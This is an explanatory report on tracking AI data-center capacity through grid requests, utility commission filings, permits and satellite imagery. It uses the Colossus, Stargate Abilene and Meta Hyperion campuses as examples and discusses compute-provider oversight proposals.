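# Observing self-built AI data centers through power demand, permits and satellite imagery

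## What outsiders can no longer see when an AI company owns its data centers

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, full of specialised computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. The largest have a capacity of more than 1,000 megawatts, enough for a mid-sized city, according to Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a public database of such sites. Many developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time) rent this capacity from cloud firms, but some build and own it. Renting leaves records with the cloud firms, so regulators, researchers and journalists who want to know how much computing power a developer has will find fewer records when it owns its data centers. They then have to study the site itself, using its power supply, permits and satellite images.

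### Chips, clusters and campuses

AI data centers do most of their computing on accelerators, processors designed for the simple, highly parallel arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best known. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines the units above the chip. A node is a single computer, often with several accelerators. A cluster is a group of linked nodes that can work on one job together, and a data center is the facility that hosts clusters and keeps them powered and cool.

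Epoch AI's figures cover whole campuses. It counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other (under about 10 km, as a rule of thumb) and share a hardware owner or a facility operator, whether or not a network connects them. The total for a campus may therefore be larger than the largest cluster on it.

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers using huge quantities of data. The effort is usually measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Training Grok 4, a model from the developer xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A 2024 iPad Pro, whose AI circuitry performs 38 trillion operations a second, would need some 400,000 years to do that many, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. xAI instead used the equivalent of roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The computation used to train the most advanced models grows about fivefold a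 year. Finished models also need chips, because answering users takes more computation.

These chips must sit close together to exchange data quickly. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet just over two metres tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a non-AI rack. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which air alone cannot remove fast enough. So a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and transfers the heat to water, which carries it to chillers or cooling towers that release it outdoors.

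### Who owns the walls and who owns the chips

Large sites follow three main ownership arrangements. The table gives one example of each, with Epoch AI's current estimates. IT power is the electrical capacity available to servers and networking, excluding cooling. A site's capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit for comparing different chips, is the number of Nvidia H100s that would match its peak rate in 8-bit arithmetic.

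| Arrangement | Example | IT power | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer owns the site | Colossus 2, Memphis: SpaceX, which now owns xAI | 946 MW | 1,112,000 H100e |
| A cloud firm owns it for a developer | New Carlisle, Indiana: Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e |
| A landlord leases to a cloud firm, which rents to a developer | Abilene, Texas: Crusoe, to Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e |

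Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the Abilene campus, but according to Sacra's *GPU Clouds Becoming AI Landlords*, the infrastructure company Crusoe is building the campus, co-owns it and leases it to Oracle, which operates it and rents the computing to others. Both descriptions can be right, since one company can own the buildings and another the servers. Such arrangements are common. *Neoclouds*, by measuredai, reports that CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out GPUs, delivers its services from 49 data centers and leases essentially all of them from third parties.

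Colossus 2 is a self-built data center because a company that develops frontier models built and owns it. It still counts as one although another company also uses its chips. SpaceX disclosed in its share prospectus, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that it was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 and had also sold Anthropic capacity across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2.

Some developers are leasing data centers rather than building their own. OpenAI pivoted from building to renting in 2026, according to *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing* (Hsiao, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and that by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Anthropic's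 new programme, Anthropic Direct, is also a form of leasing. Partners will find the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and Anthropic will pay them rent, though *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as essentially standing up its own data centers. Outsiders therefore lose the most records on companies such as SpaceX and Google, which build for their own models, and fewer on OpenAI and Anthropic.

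### Four questions in one word

"Visibility" covers four questions that need different evidence: whether a site exists and where, how large it is in megawatts or chips, whether it is running, and who uses it and for what.

Confirming that a data center exists may not reveal whether it is operating or who uses it. A photograph of a newly roofed hall shows that a site exists, but the hall may stay empty for months. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, developers and cloud firms often keep their arrangement for a particular site secret, so Epoch AI could measure a site perfectly and still not know its user. The user can also change without any change to the building, as when Colossus 1 gained Anthropic as a customer through a contract in May 2026.

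A regulator may have the legal power to demand a company's files, but other outsiders depend on what companies and public bodies publish. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, said the reason for the database was that insiders have a lot of proprietary data that many other people lack.

### The paper trail of a tenant

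When an AI company rents data centers, the owner often has its own disclosure duties. SpaceX had to describe its business to investors before selling shares, which is how the public learned that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and that either side could cancel on 90 days' notice.

Landlords can disclose even more. TeraWulf, which develops data center campuses, announced a 20-year agreement with Anthropic for a campus in Hawesville, Kentucky. Techzine's *TeraWulf signs AI mega-deal with Anthropic* reported that the campus will have about 401 MW of IT capacity, with the first phase due in the second half of 2027 and the whole campus in early 2028. *TeraWulf Energy Plan Attachments*, a document before the state's utility regulator, puts TeraWulf's spending on buildings and site works at $3.5 to $4.0 billion and Anthropic's spending on computing equipment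 at about $10 billion. TeraWulf has thus disclosed the site's location, size, schedule and tenant before it exists, but not its purpose.

Lenders and guarantors leave similar traces. A financing vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic carries about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. capefearadvisors traced this arrangement through the filings of four other companies in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A regulatory filing disclosed OpenAI's 20-year lease in Ohio and the $105 billion financing commitment from Nvidia that came with it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data center in US*. Crusoe published the power capacity and number of GPUs at Abilene in its 2024 impact report.

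Renting makes public disclosure more likely but doesn't guarantee it. As capefearadvisors points out, the deals that name a customer tend to be the smaller ones. Google's and Amazon's filings include their business with Anthropic only as part of a larger total.

Compute providers, which rent accelerators to AI developers, also keep records that never become public. They check who their customers are, bill for chips and hours, and log the state of their machines and network to keep them working. These records bear most directly on how the accelerators are used.

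When an AI company owns its data center, there is no lease announcement, no landlord to name it as a tenant and no cloud invoice. Usage logs still exist, because nobody can run a large cluster without them, but the company whose conduct is in question holds them. Outsiders can still use permits, utility cases, chip makers' sales figures and any financial statements the owner publishes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating who owns the world's Nvidia chips uses analysts' estimates and reported capital spending for the big cloud firms. For xAI, it instead works backwards from the capacity of the data centers Epoch AI has observed, so a mistake in reading a site carries over into the estimate of xAI's chips.

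### The provider as a checkpoint

Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments use compute providers' private records for oversight. They modeled this on banking, where the law requires banks to identify customers, keep records and stop suspicious payments. A compute provider would secure the models and data in its care, keep records of large customers' usage, verify what those customers report about their work, and enforce rules by withholding access to its chips.

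A law could require developers to notify the government before any training run above 10^26 operations, the threshold in a 2023 US executive order that has since lapsed. The developer would tell its provider what it intends to run, and the provider would compare this with what the chips do and report any mismatch to the regulator. The provider could also refuse to start a large run until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

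A provider can sometimes tell from the bill alone that a customer has not crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so a customer who rents 10,000 of them for 30 days cannot exceed roughly 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold. A customer who rents 20,000 for the same period could just cross it, so the provider would need more detailed data from operation counters on the chips, traffic between nodes, and power draw. Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably use these measurements to tell large-scale training from everyday use of a finished model without reading the customer's code, though it could not tell which data went into the training.

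A developer could get around this by splitting a run among several providers so that each sees only a harmless-looking fraction. The proposal is meant to make this difficult by setting the threshold just above existing models. A new generation of models usually takes about ten times the compute of the last, so a developer would need more than ten providers, and few companies can supply capacity on that scale. The checkpoint could also apply abroad, giving the US government legal power over machines that export controls cannot reach. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examined 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that US companies operated 18% of them by number but 48% by investment value.

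All of this assumes that the provider and the developer are different firms. Where they are one firm, or closely tied, Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both gain from fast progress. Under their proposal, a company could not escape its duties by labelling its usage internal. But self-reporting is a weaker check than a report from a counterparty, so they turn to other instruments, including spot checks, whistleblower protection, operating licences and antitrust law.

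When an AI developer owns its data centers, outsiders lose the cloud provider as a checkpoint. This loss is somewhat smaller than the simple version of the proposal implies, because the provider was never independent. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and competitors. Competition may make them more useful as checkpoints. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, Forlini reports, that these suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs, and a rival with that view of a developer's workload has less reason to cover for it than a partner would. Both situations exist at Colossus 2, where SpaceX could act as a checkpoint on Anthropic but nobody is in a position to do the same for SpaceX.

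### What has to be true for outside observation to work

If no counterparty reports on a data center, outsiders have to get their evidence from the site itself. Whether they can do so depends on five premises, each of which relies on the ones before it.

1. **Frontier AI needs much compute.** Grok 4's operation count and the fivefold annual growth support this for the leading edge. It is less secure for anything behind the edge, since better algorithms keep lowering the cost of training a model of given ability. A site too small to matter this year may matter later with the same chips in it.

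2. **Much compute needs much power and heat rejection.** The physics is not in doubt, but the exchange rate moves. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the doubling time of the record for a single site at ten months for power and seven months for computing capacity. Together these imply that computing per watt at the record-holding sites has grown about 1.4-fold a year, so an old conversion factor soon understates what a megawatt can do.

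3. **Power and heat rejection leave public traces.** Cooling units stand outdoors, backup generators line the buildings, a substation sits nearby, and local authorities issue permits for much of it. The objection is that a determined owner could avoid this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mentions underwater sites, tight operational security, and training spread over many smaller clusters. For a company racing to open a gigawatt campus with thousands of construction workers on it, concealment looks impractical. Dispersal is the more serious worry, because it needs no secrecy, only sites too modest to attract attention.

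4. **The traces convert into computing capacity.** Cooling equipment indicates heat, heat indicates IT power, and IT power indicates a number of chips, provided the observer knows which chips. The proviso is a large one. By Epoch AI's figures, Abilene yields about 1,240 H100e per megawatt and New Carlisle about 790, so an observer who measured the power correctly and assumed the wrong hardware could be off by a factor of 1.6.

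5. **Capacity tells us something about AI development.** It puts a ceiling on what anyone could train at a site in a given time. It does not reveal whether the chips are training a new model or answering users' questions, or even whose model they are running. At Colossus 2 the owner trains its own model and rents capacity to a competitor, so the site's full capacity overstates what SpaceX has for Grok, and the size of the buildings gives no clue to the split.

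## The different megawatt figures attached to one site

The developer of Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus that OpenAI uses, announced it as a 1.2-gigawatt (1,200-megawatt) site, while Epoch AI's database lists it at 824 megawatts. Both figures are right, because the larger one covers everything on the campus that uses electricity and the smaller one covers only the computers. Other published figures may describe a power plant, a grid connection or a request for power that no utility has approved, so an observer has to find out what a figure measures before using it to estimate the number of chips.

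### What each figure measures

| Figure | What it measures | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Requested grid capacity | The power a company has asked a utility to supply | The utility may supply less, or supply it years later |
| Contracted capacity | The power a utility has agreed to supply | The contract may oblige the site to cut its use when demand is high |
| Substation rating | The most power that the equipment linking the site to the grid can carry | The utility may deliver less than the rating |
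| On-site generating capacity | The maximum output of power plants that serve the site directly | The plants may replace grid power instead of adding to it |
| Backup generator capacity | The maximum output of generators that start when the main supply fails | Backup may cover the whole site or only part of it |
| Facility power | The electrical capacity of the whole site, including cooling and losses | It exceeds what the computers can use |
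| IT power | The electrical capacity available to servers and networking | It leaves out cooling, so it understates the demand on the grid |
| Average draw | The power the site uses, averaged over a period | It falls well below capacity |

Only the average draw describes electricity that a site has used. The rest are ceilings or plans.

### From IT power to facility power

Epoch AI links the two capacities that matter most for counting chips with a short formula:

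facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the energy a whole facility uses over some period divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. Peak PUE is the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. A site with 100 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4 needs 140 MW to run everything at once. Peak PUE tends to be slightly higher than ordinary PUE because cooling uses the most power on hot summer days, while a yearly average includes the winter.

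Unless it has evidence about a particular site, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else. It bases these defaults on published averages. Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports an average of 1.44 for data centers of at least 30 MW, and the research firm SemiAnalysis used 1.35 for a typical rented facility full of recent Nvidia chips. Peak PUE should exceed the average, so 1.4 is on the low side if AI sites match the Uptime Institute's figure and about right if they match SemiAnalysis's.

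An estimate of IT power from facility power depends on the assumed ratio between them. A facility power of 1,000 MW implies 833 MW of IT power at a ratio of 1.2 and 714 MW at 1.4. The ratio varies with climate and cooling method. The developer Vantage reports 1.4 GW of IT power for another Stargate site, in Shackelford County, Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimates that this corresponds to about 2 GW of facility power, because Texas summers are hot and the site's closed-loop cooling is less efficient than evaporative cooling.

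Across the 96 sites in its database, Epoch AI counts 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, a ratio of 1.3. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, or roughly 12 to 16 GW of the facility total. Someone could therefore correctly describe the same sites as using 12 GW, housing 15 GW of computers or having a capacity of 20 GW. An analyst who mistook an average draw of 12 GW for facility power and divided it by 1.3 would get about 9 GW of IT power, which is 40% too low.

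A single publisher can also change what its figures measure. When Epoch AI launched the database, it tracked facility power, and *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) used that measure to forecast which sites would pass 1 GW in 2026. Its site pages now show IT power first. Abilene's current 824 MW of IT power means well over 1 GW for the facility, but a reader who compared the 824 MW with the earlier forecast of 1 GW might conclude that the campus had fallen short.

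### Stargate Abilene: six estimates for a leased campus

At Abilene, Crusoe is the landlord, Oracle the tenant and OpenAI the user. Crusoe (2024) announced a joint venture to pay for the first two buildings and gave their capacity as 206 MW, or 103 MW each. Five months later, Crusoe (2025) announced an expansion to eight buildings and 1.2 GW, or 150 MW each. Crusoe didn't specify in either announcement which kind of power it meant, so a reader could easily have assumed that the later buildings would be about 50% larger.

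Oracle clarified the figures in September 2026, when it told investors that six of the eight buildings represented 618 MW and 75% of total capacity. That is 103 MW per building and 824 MW for the campus. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* treats the 824 MW as IT power. The 1.2 GW figure is consistent with facility power.

Epoch AI compared six sources for facility power, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building. Some were direct reports of capacity, and others were its own estimates from cooling equipment and chips. It chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent figure. This is 1.43 times the IT power, close to Epoch AI's default ratio. Over eight buildings, the lowest and highest figures differ by 408 MW, more than the entire IT power of xAI's Colossus 1.

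Crusoe's *Impact Report 2024* gives an average design PUE of 1.2 to 1.3 for its data centers, which would put each building at 124 to 134 MW, below all six estimates. The lower range is compatible with those estimates because an average PUE does not describe the hottest afternoon in west Texas, when air-cooled chillers need the most power.

Several of the public figures for Abilene exist only because the developer, the tenant and the user are different companies. Crusoe announced the 206 MW because it had raised outside money and signed a tenant. Crusoe's impact report, one of Epoch AI's main sources for the campus, repeats the 206 MW and adds that each building can hold up to 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), a deal notice from Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that advised the investor Blue Owl, lists eight buildings,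 32 data halls and 300 MW of on-site generation. Oracle gave the 618 MW figure to report its progress on deliveries to a customer. A company building for itself with its own money would have had no reason to publish any of these figures. It may still volunteer some, as Elon Musk has done for xAI on the social network X, but it can choose which ones and when.

The rest of the evidence would exist whoever owned the campus. It includes an air permit application with blueprints of the first two buildings, and satellite images of the substations, gas turbines and cooling equipment. Epoch AI also uses a project profile by the builder Mortenson that describes the substations. This profile might also exist under a different owner, since Mortenson has discussed its work on a data center for Meta.

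The campus has a 200 MW substation and a 1 GW substation, which together match the headline figure. Their capacity was a less reliable guide during construction. In September 2025 Epoch AI judged the 200 MW substation sufficient for the first two buildings, but its database gives those buildings 288 MW of facility power, so at full load they would have needed the gas turbines as well.

Anyone who used the turbines to estimate the size of the finished campus would have underestimated it. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, a profile by a company that tracks energy projects, gives their initial capacity as 360 MW, based on permit documents. That is under a third of the 1,176 MW that eight buildings need. Crusoe's impact report gives 350 MW. According to Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025), the campus draws mainly on the Texas grid, and the plant will ultimately provide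 backup in place of diesel generators. Epoch AI uses backup capacity as a clue to a data center's size because it often matches peak demand, but warns that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less.

Without the disclosures from Crusoe and Oracle, outsiders could still have recognised Abilene as a gigawatt-scale campus, but they would have had no reliable way to determine that its IT power was 103 MW per building. The six estimates may also not be fully independent, since several of the direct reports may have originated with Crusoe.

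Even with these disclosures, figures published within a week of each other differed by a factor of three. On 17 April 2026 Epoch AI put Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 GW. On 22 April Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational. Epoch AI had counted four buildings and measured facility power, while Oracle's number matches the IT power of two buildings. The difference in definitions accounts for a factor of about 1.4, and the difference in the number of buildings counted as running accounts for a factor of two. Epoch AI has since moved the estimated start of the third and fourth buildings to late May.

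### Colossus 1: why the supplies do not add up

Colossus 1 is a self-built data center in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. No landlord or lender published its specifications, but the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), published its dealings with xAI in response to public concern about the site.

MLGW buys its electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company. TVA's board had to approve the supply, and it approved the first 150 MW in November 2024. TVA's chief executive, Jeff Lyash, said the company has an obligation to serve and can only set conditions, according to Louisville Public Media's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024). One condition was that xAI develop a programme to reduce its load during peak consumption.

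MLGW (2025) reported that by May 2025 xAI had requested 300 MW in two steps of 150 MW and was receiving the first, with 8 MW from an existing substation and 142 MW from a new one. The second step still needed TVA's approval and another substation, so the requested capacity was twice what had been approved and delivered. WHVO's *TVA board votes to extend operations at two major coal plants* reported that in February 2026 the TVA board authorised up to 150 MW of additional firm power for xAI through MLGW. This would complete the 300 MW request.

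Satellite images come close to the same total. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* identifies three substations at the site. A map that MLGW annotated in 2024 gives 8 MW for one and 150 MW for another. The study infers about 150 MW for the third because it is roughly the same size as the 150 MW substation next door, so the estimate relies on MLGW's rating as well as the images. Ratings can also differ from the power delivered, since the substation marked as 150 MW on the map was delivering 142 MW.

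Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* uses images taken in May 2026 to count 12 gas turbines at the site, of about 16.5 MW each (198 MW altogether), and 119 Tesla Megapack batteries with a combined output of about 120 MW. Adding 300 MW from the grid brings the total to 618 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates the IT power at 340 MW.

Cooling and other overhead account for part of the gap. At a peak PUE of 1.4, 340 MW of IT power requires 476 MW of facility power. Colossus 1 now relies on cooling towers, which may justify a lower PUE. A PUE of 1.2 would give 408 MW.

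The batteries also account for some of the difference between the figures. Their 120 MW is the rate at which they can release stored energy until they run out, not power they generate. Recharging them from the grid or the turbines adds to demand. Cleanview leaves them out when it puts the site's total power capacity at about 500 MW. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) describes them as backup for outages and periods when the grid is short of power.

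Grid power and turbines can also replace each other. Turbines powered the first phase of Colossus 1 before the new substation was ready, and Epoch AI estimates that the site had 278 MW of IT power in February 2025. Its grid supply at that time would have been a badly low estimate of its size. The Chamber expected the remaining turbines to become backup once the last substation was connected. xAI has signed an agreement with MLGW and TVA to cut its grid use when demand is high, and at those times the turbines and batteries can replace part of the 300 MW.

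If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the computers alone could use more than the 300 MW the grid supplies, and with cooling the site would need 108 to 176 MW beyond that at full load. The turbines can provide the difference, but they would then be part of the regular supply, not just backup. Alternatively, the site may rarely reach full load. At 60–80% of 476 MW, it would draw 286 to 381 MW on average, a range that includes the grid's 300 MW. Capacity figures cannot show which is true, but records of how many hours the turbines run could.

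Two of the site's figures are nearly equal and easy to confuse. When Anthropic rented the whole site in May 2026, it gave the capacity as more than 300 MW, which Epoch AI presumes to be IT power. The grid supply is also 300 MW. The Federation of American Scientists compares Epoch AI's cooling-based estimates of roughly 200 to 500 MW with a "published expected capacity of 300 MW" and finds them in line. If that 300 MW is MLGW's grid figure, it leaves out the turbines, so the agreement is weak support for the estimates.

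Musk's latest announcement about Colossus 2 raises the same problem on a larger scale. On 29 November 2026 he posted that a new high-voltage connection to TVA would bring the site almost 1 GW more power. TVA has not given a capacity or date for the connection, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). According to Cleanview, the site had about 1.3 GW of turbines and no utility power in May. The new connection could therefore supply more computers or let SpaceX switch off turbines that supply the existing ones.

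## Grid connection requests and utility filings

Most self-built data centers get at least some of their electricity from a utility. The utility meters the site and may need public approval for new power plants or lines, so it keeps records even when there is no landlord or cloud provider to do so. Its filings can reveal a site years before any chips arrive. But the customer supplies the demand figures in those filings and can often keep its name and calculations out of the public version.

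### From request to construction

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between US states. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) proposes to define a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer that needs at least 50 MW at a single site and connects at more than 69 kV. Such a customer joins the grid in roughly five steps, though the order can vary.

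| Step | What happens | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The company asks a utility for a number of megawatts at a site | Totals in the load forecasts of utilities and grid operators |
| Study | The utility and the grid operator test whether the network can carry the load | Planned grid upgrades, often without the customer's name |
| Service agreement | The utility and the customer settle the price, minimum payments and duration | A summary or a redacted copy, if a regulator needs one |
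| Commission case | The utility asks state regulators to approve power plants or lines | An application, testimony and hearings, with redactions |
| Construction | The utility builds substations, lines and plants | The works themselves and updates on their cost |

A utility commission case is often the first step that links a specific amount of power to a location. Before that, outsiders mostly see totals, such as AES Ohio's forecast of more than 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its current peak. Readers can't identify from such a forecast which companies requested the power.

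Regional grid operators run the transmission network in much of the country. They include PJM in the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, MISO from Louisiana up to Manitoba, and ERCOT in most of Texas. ERCOT reports large-load requests as totals without customers' names. According to FERC, a customer new to PJM's network applies for transmission service, while a utility that already has service only notifies PJM of the extra load and amends its agreement. A data center that buys power from an existing utility can therefore appear in PJM's plans under the utility's name.

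Power plants request grid connections through a different, more public process than data centers do. Grid operators publish queues that list each proposed plant's size, type and location. A plant in a queue may serve the whole region, so it is weak evidence of a data center. If a plant belongs to a data center, adding its megawatts to the data center's own request would count the same project twice.

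The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in the central plains, has created a faster connection process for power plants that serve only one large load and are no more than two substations away from it. Anyone who can see such a request learns that a large load is planned nearby. SPP also requires real-time data on each large load's consumption. These data would be far more informative than a forecast, but they go to SPP, not the public.

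### Requests that never become data centers

A developer that wants 500 MW may ask three utilities for it and build wherever it can get power first. The requests then add up to 1,500 MW, although the developer will build 500 MW at most. Each utility may not know about the requests made to the others. Other developers have no tenant and request power hoping to sell the land with a grid connection.

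SPP tries to discourage speculative requests with a non-refundable fee of $10,000 and a study deposit of $100,000, plus another $200,000 if the site needs a more detailed electrical study. FERC accepted that the deposits would deter such requests. They may deter a speculator with little money, but a company planning a $10 billion campus could easily pay $310,000 in several places to keep its options open.

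Nobody publishes a reliable national figure for the share of requested capacity that gets built, and the closest substitute is a count of projects. *Mapped* (Sergent, 2026) uses data from Cleanview, whose list has more than 3,000 data centers, and reports that they are unlikely to all be completed. Developers have cancelled 45 of them, and about 450 have no completion date. The cancellations are only 1.5% of the list, but that is weak evidence of how many of the rest will open, since a dormant project can stay on a list indefinitely. The counts also give a 20 MW building the same weight as a 500 MW building.

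Forecasts based on requests can change quickly. ComEd, the utility for the Chicago area, told PJM to expect 11 GW of additional large-load demand by 2040, 6 GW more than it had submitted a year earlier. PJM forecast that its peak demand would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, including 30 GW from data centers, but later cut its 2030 forecast by 875 MW after improving its methods. A request can help locate a possible site, but it is evidence of capacity only once the customer commits money or construction begins.

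### Federal rules and state discretion

In October 2025 the US energy secretary asked FERC to consider standard procedures for connecting large loads. FERC responded on 18 June 2026 with orders to the grid operators. It gave PJM 60 days to defend its existing rules or propose changes. The orders set no single national tariff and leave each operator to develop its own terms, as the law firm Willkie explains in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026).

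*Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) reports that five operators have since submitted reforms. According to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026), PJM proposed on 16 November to study large loads and power plants together in a one-year review, while others focused on flexible loads, cost transparency, and customers that bring their own generation. These are still proposals. PJM's plan could make data centers much easier to find if PJM published load requests in the same detail as power plant requests, but a joint study doesn't require that.

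FERC's order to PJM calls for more transparency about the cost of grid upgrades. It is meant to keep the grid reliable and to stop other customers from paying for a data center's connection. It doesn't address who will use the computers or what for. FERC also doesn't want the reforms to disrupt agreements that companies have already made.

States keep much of the authority over how utilities serve their customers. According to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan in October, partly because the plan's rules for cutting power to large loads that lack matching new generation intruded on state jurisdiction. Whether the public learns a customer's name, demand or contract terms therefore depends heavily on the state commission and its decision in each case, as a single vote in Louisiana shows.

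### How Hyperion appeared before Meta did

Hyperion is Meta's data center campus in Richland Parish, in rural north-east Louisiana. In July 2024 a Delaware company, Laidley LLC, asked parish officials to consider a data center that it called Project Sucre and valued at $5 billion or more. POWER's *Entergy Louisiana Eyes 2.2 GW of New Gas-Fired Generation* reported that Laidley also applied that summer for a water quality certification to clear and grade more than 2,250 acres of farmland near the village of Holly Ridge.

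On 30 October the utility Entergy Louisiana asked the Louisiana Public Service Commission to approve three gas plants of 754 MW each, or 2,262 MW in total. Entergy redacted the customer's name. Floodlight's *Huge gas plant eyed to power mystery $5B Louisiana data center* describes hundreds of pages of redacted documents but still gives the location, the size of the plants, the 300 to 500 expected jobs and the 1,500 MW of solar power the customer wanted. Meta confirmed on 4 December that the data center was its own.

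By early November 2024, these documents together showed where a company was planning a gigawatt-scale data center and roughly how much power it might use, but not who the owner was. Power was also a better guide to the project's size than money. The capacity of the three plants did not change, while Meta announced an investment of $10 billion, twice Laidley's minimum investment, and the company that took over the campus in 2025 borrowed about $27 billion.

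Louisiana regulators approved Entergy's new power plants and lines for Meta's $10 billion data center by four votes to one on 20 August 2025. S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025) reported that Entergy expected them to take three to four years to build. The application therefore became public about four or five years before the last of the equipment was due.

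### What the gas plants say about the campus

Meta told the commission that it might need 2.2 GW, which is almost exactly the capacity of the three plants. A utility normally counts everything behind the meter as load, so the 2.2 GW is probably facility power. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, IT power would be about 1.6 to 1.8 GW.

The close match between plants and demand may be partly coincidental. *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* (Miller, 2026) notes that Laidley increased its expected load after Entergy had applied. Entergy responded by proposing more transmission equipment but kept the same three plants.

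In spring 2026, Entergy asked for approval of seven more power plants to serve a second data center beside the first (Alliance for Affordable Energy, *Meta Demands More Energy & Entergy Plans for More Gas-Fired Power*, 2026). The customer for this request was Evest LLC, which WWNO's *Judge sends Meta subpoena fight to full Public Service Commission* (2026) identifies as a Meta subsidiary. *Meta Hides Data Center Info* (Arbaje, 2026) gives the seven plants' combined capacity as 5,278 MW, which would bring the campus total to ten plants and 7,540 MW.

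Arbaje puts the peak computing demand that Meta is planning for at about 5 GW. If "computing" means IT power, the campus needs 6 to 7 GW with cooling, and the rest of the plants' 7.5 GW capacity provides a margin for breakdowns and maintenance. If the 5 GW already includes cooling, IT power is only 3.6 to 4.2 GW. The public figures therefore leave a range of 3.6 to 5 GW for IT power. An analyst who assumed that the campus would again need all of the plants' capacity would estimate 6.3 GW, using a ratio of facility power to IT power of 1.2, which is above that range.

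It is also easy to confuse the 5,000 MW of demand for the whole campus after the expansion with the 5,278 MW of new generating capacity for the expansion alone. Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Commission rules Meta can withhold critical data center information* gives a rough check on the demand figure. It reports that the expansion raises demand to more than twice the level Meta had previously disclosed. With 2.2 GW as the earlier level, that means more than 4.4 GW, which is consistent with 5,000 MW.

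The utility case shows that only six of the ten plants would be in Richland Parish. The other four, totaling 3,016 MW, would be elsewhere in the state. Images of the campus would not show them, and nothing about their appearance would connect them to Meta.

Entergy has kept its assumed load factor confidential. The load factor is a site's average demand divided by its peak demand, and is needed to estimate annual electricity use from the peak. At the usual 60–80%, a campus with a 5,000 MW peak would draw 3,000 to 4,000 MW on average. Consultants for the groups opposing the plants called Entergy's assumption "very high for any load", which suggests it is above that range. Entergy has also redacted most of its estimates of fuel and other operating costs.

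### How far to trust the utility's number

The utility case for Hyperion is weak independent confirmation of the data center's size, even though a utility has to plan around that size and defend its plan under questioning. Entergy took its demand figure from Meta and did not test any other, and when opponents asked it to justify seven plants, it referred them to Meta's claims, according to Arbaje, who works for one of the opposing groups. Entergy also earns a return of about 9.7% on what it builds, so it has little reason to question a high forecast.

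Meta's financial commitment is stronger evidence than the forecast. Its proposed 20-year contract has minimum charges that include the annual cost of the new plants, which a company would be unlikely to accept for a campus it didn't expect to use. But the contract lets Meta reduce its demand or leave early, and Entergy could then try to recover the remaining costs from other customers. The commitment shows that Meta is serious about a very large campus, but it is less useful for deciding between 4 GW and 5 GW.

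### The dispute over Meta's data

In June 2026, the Alliance for Affordable Energy, a Louisiana consumer group, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a national advocacy group, asked for a subpoena to get Meta's own calculations. The judge had rejected their similar request in the first case as too late. The transcript from the Louisiana Public Service Commission (2026) shows that this time they asked for five categories of information and the judge granted two. Meta would have to substantiate its investment and permanent jobs, and the amount of electricity it needed.

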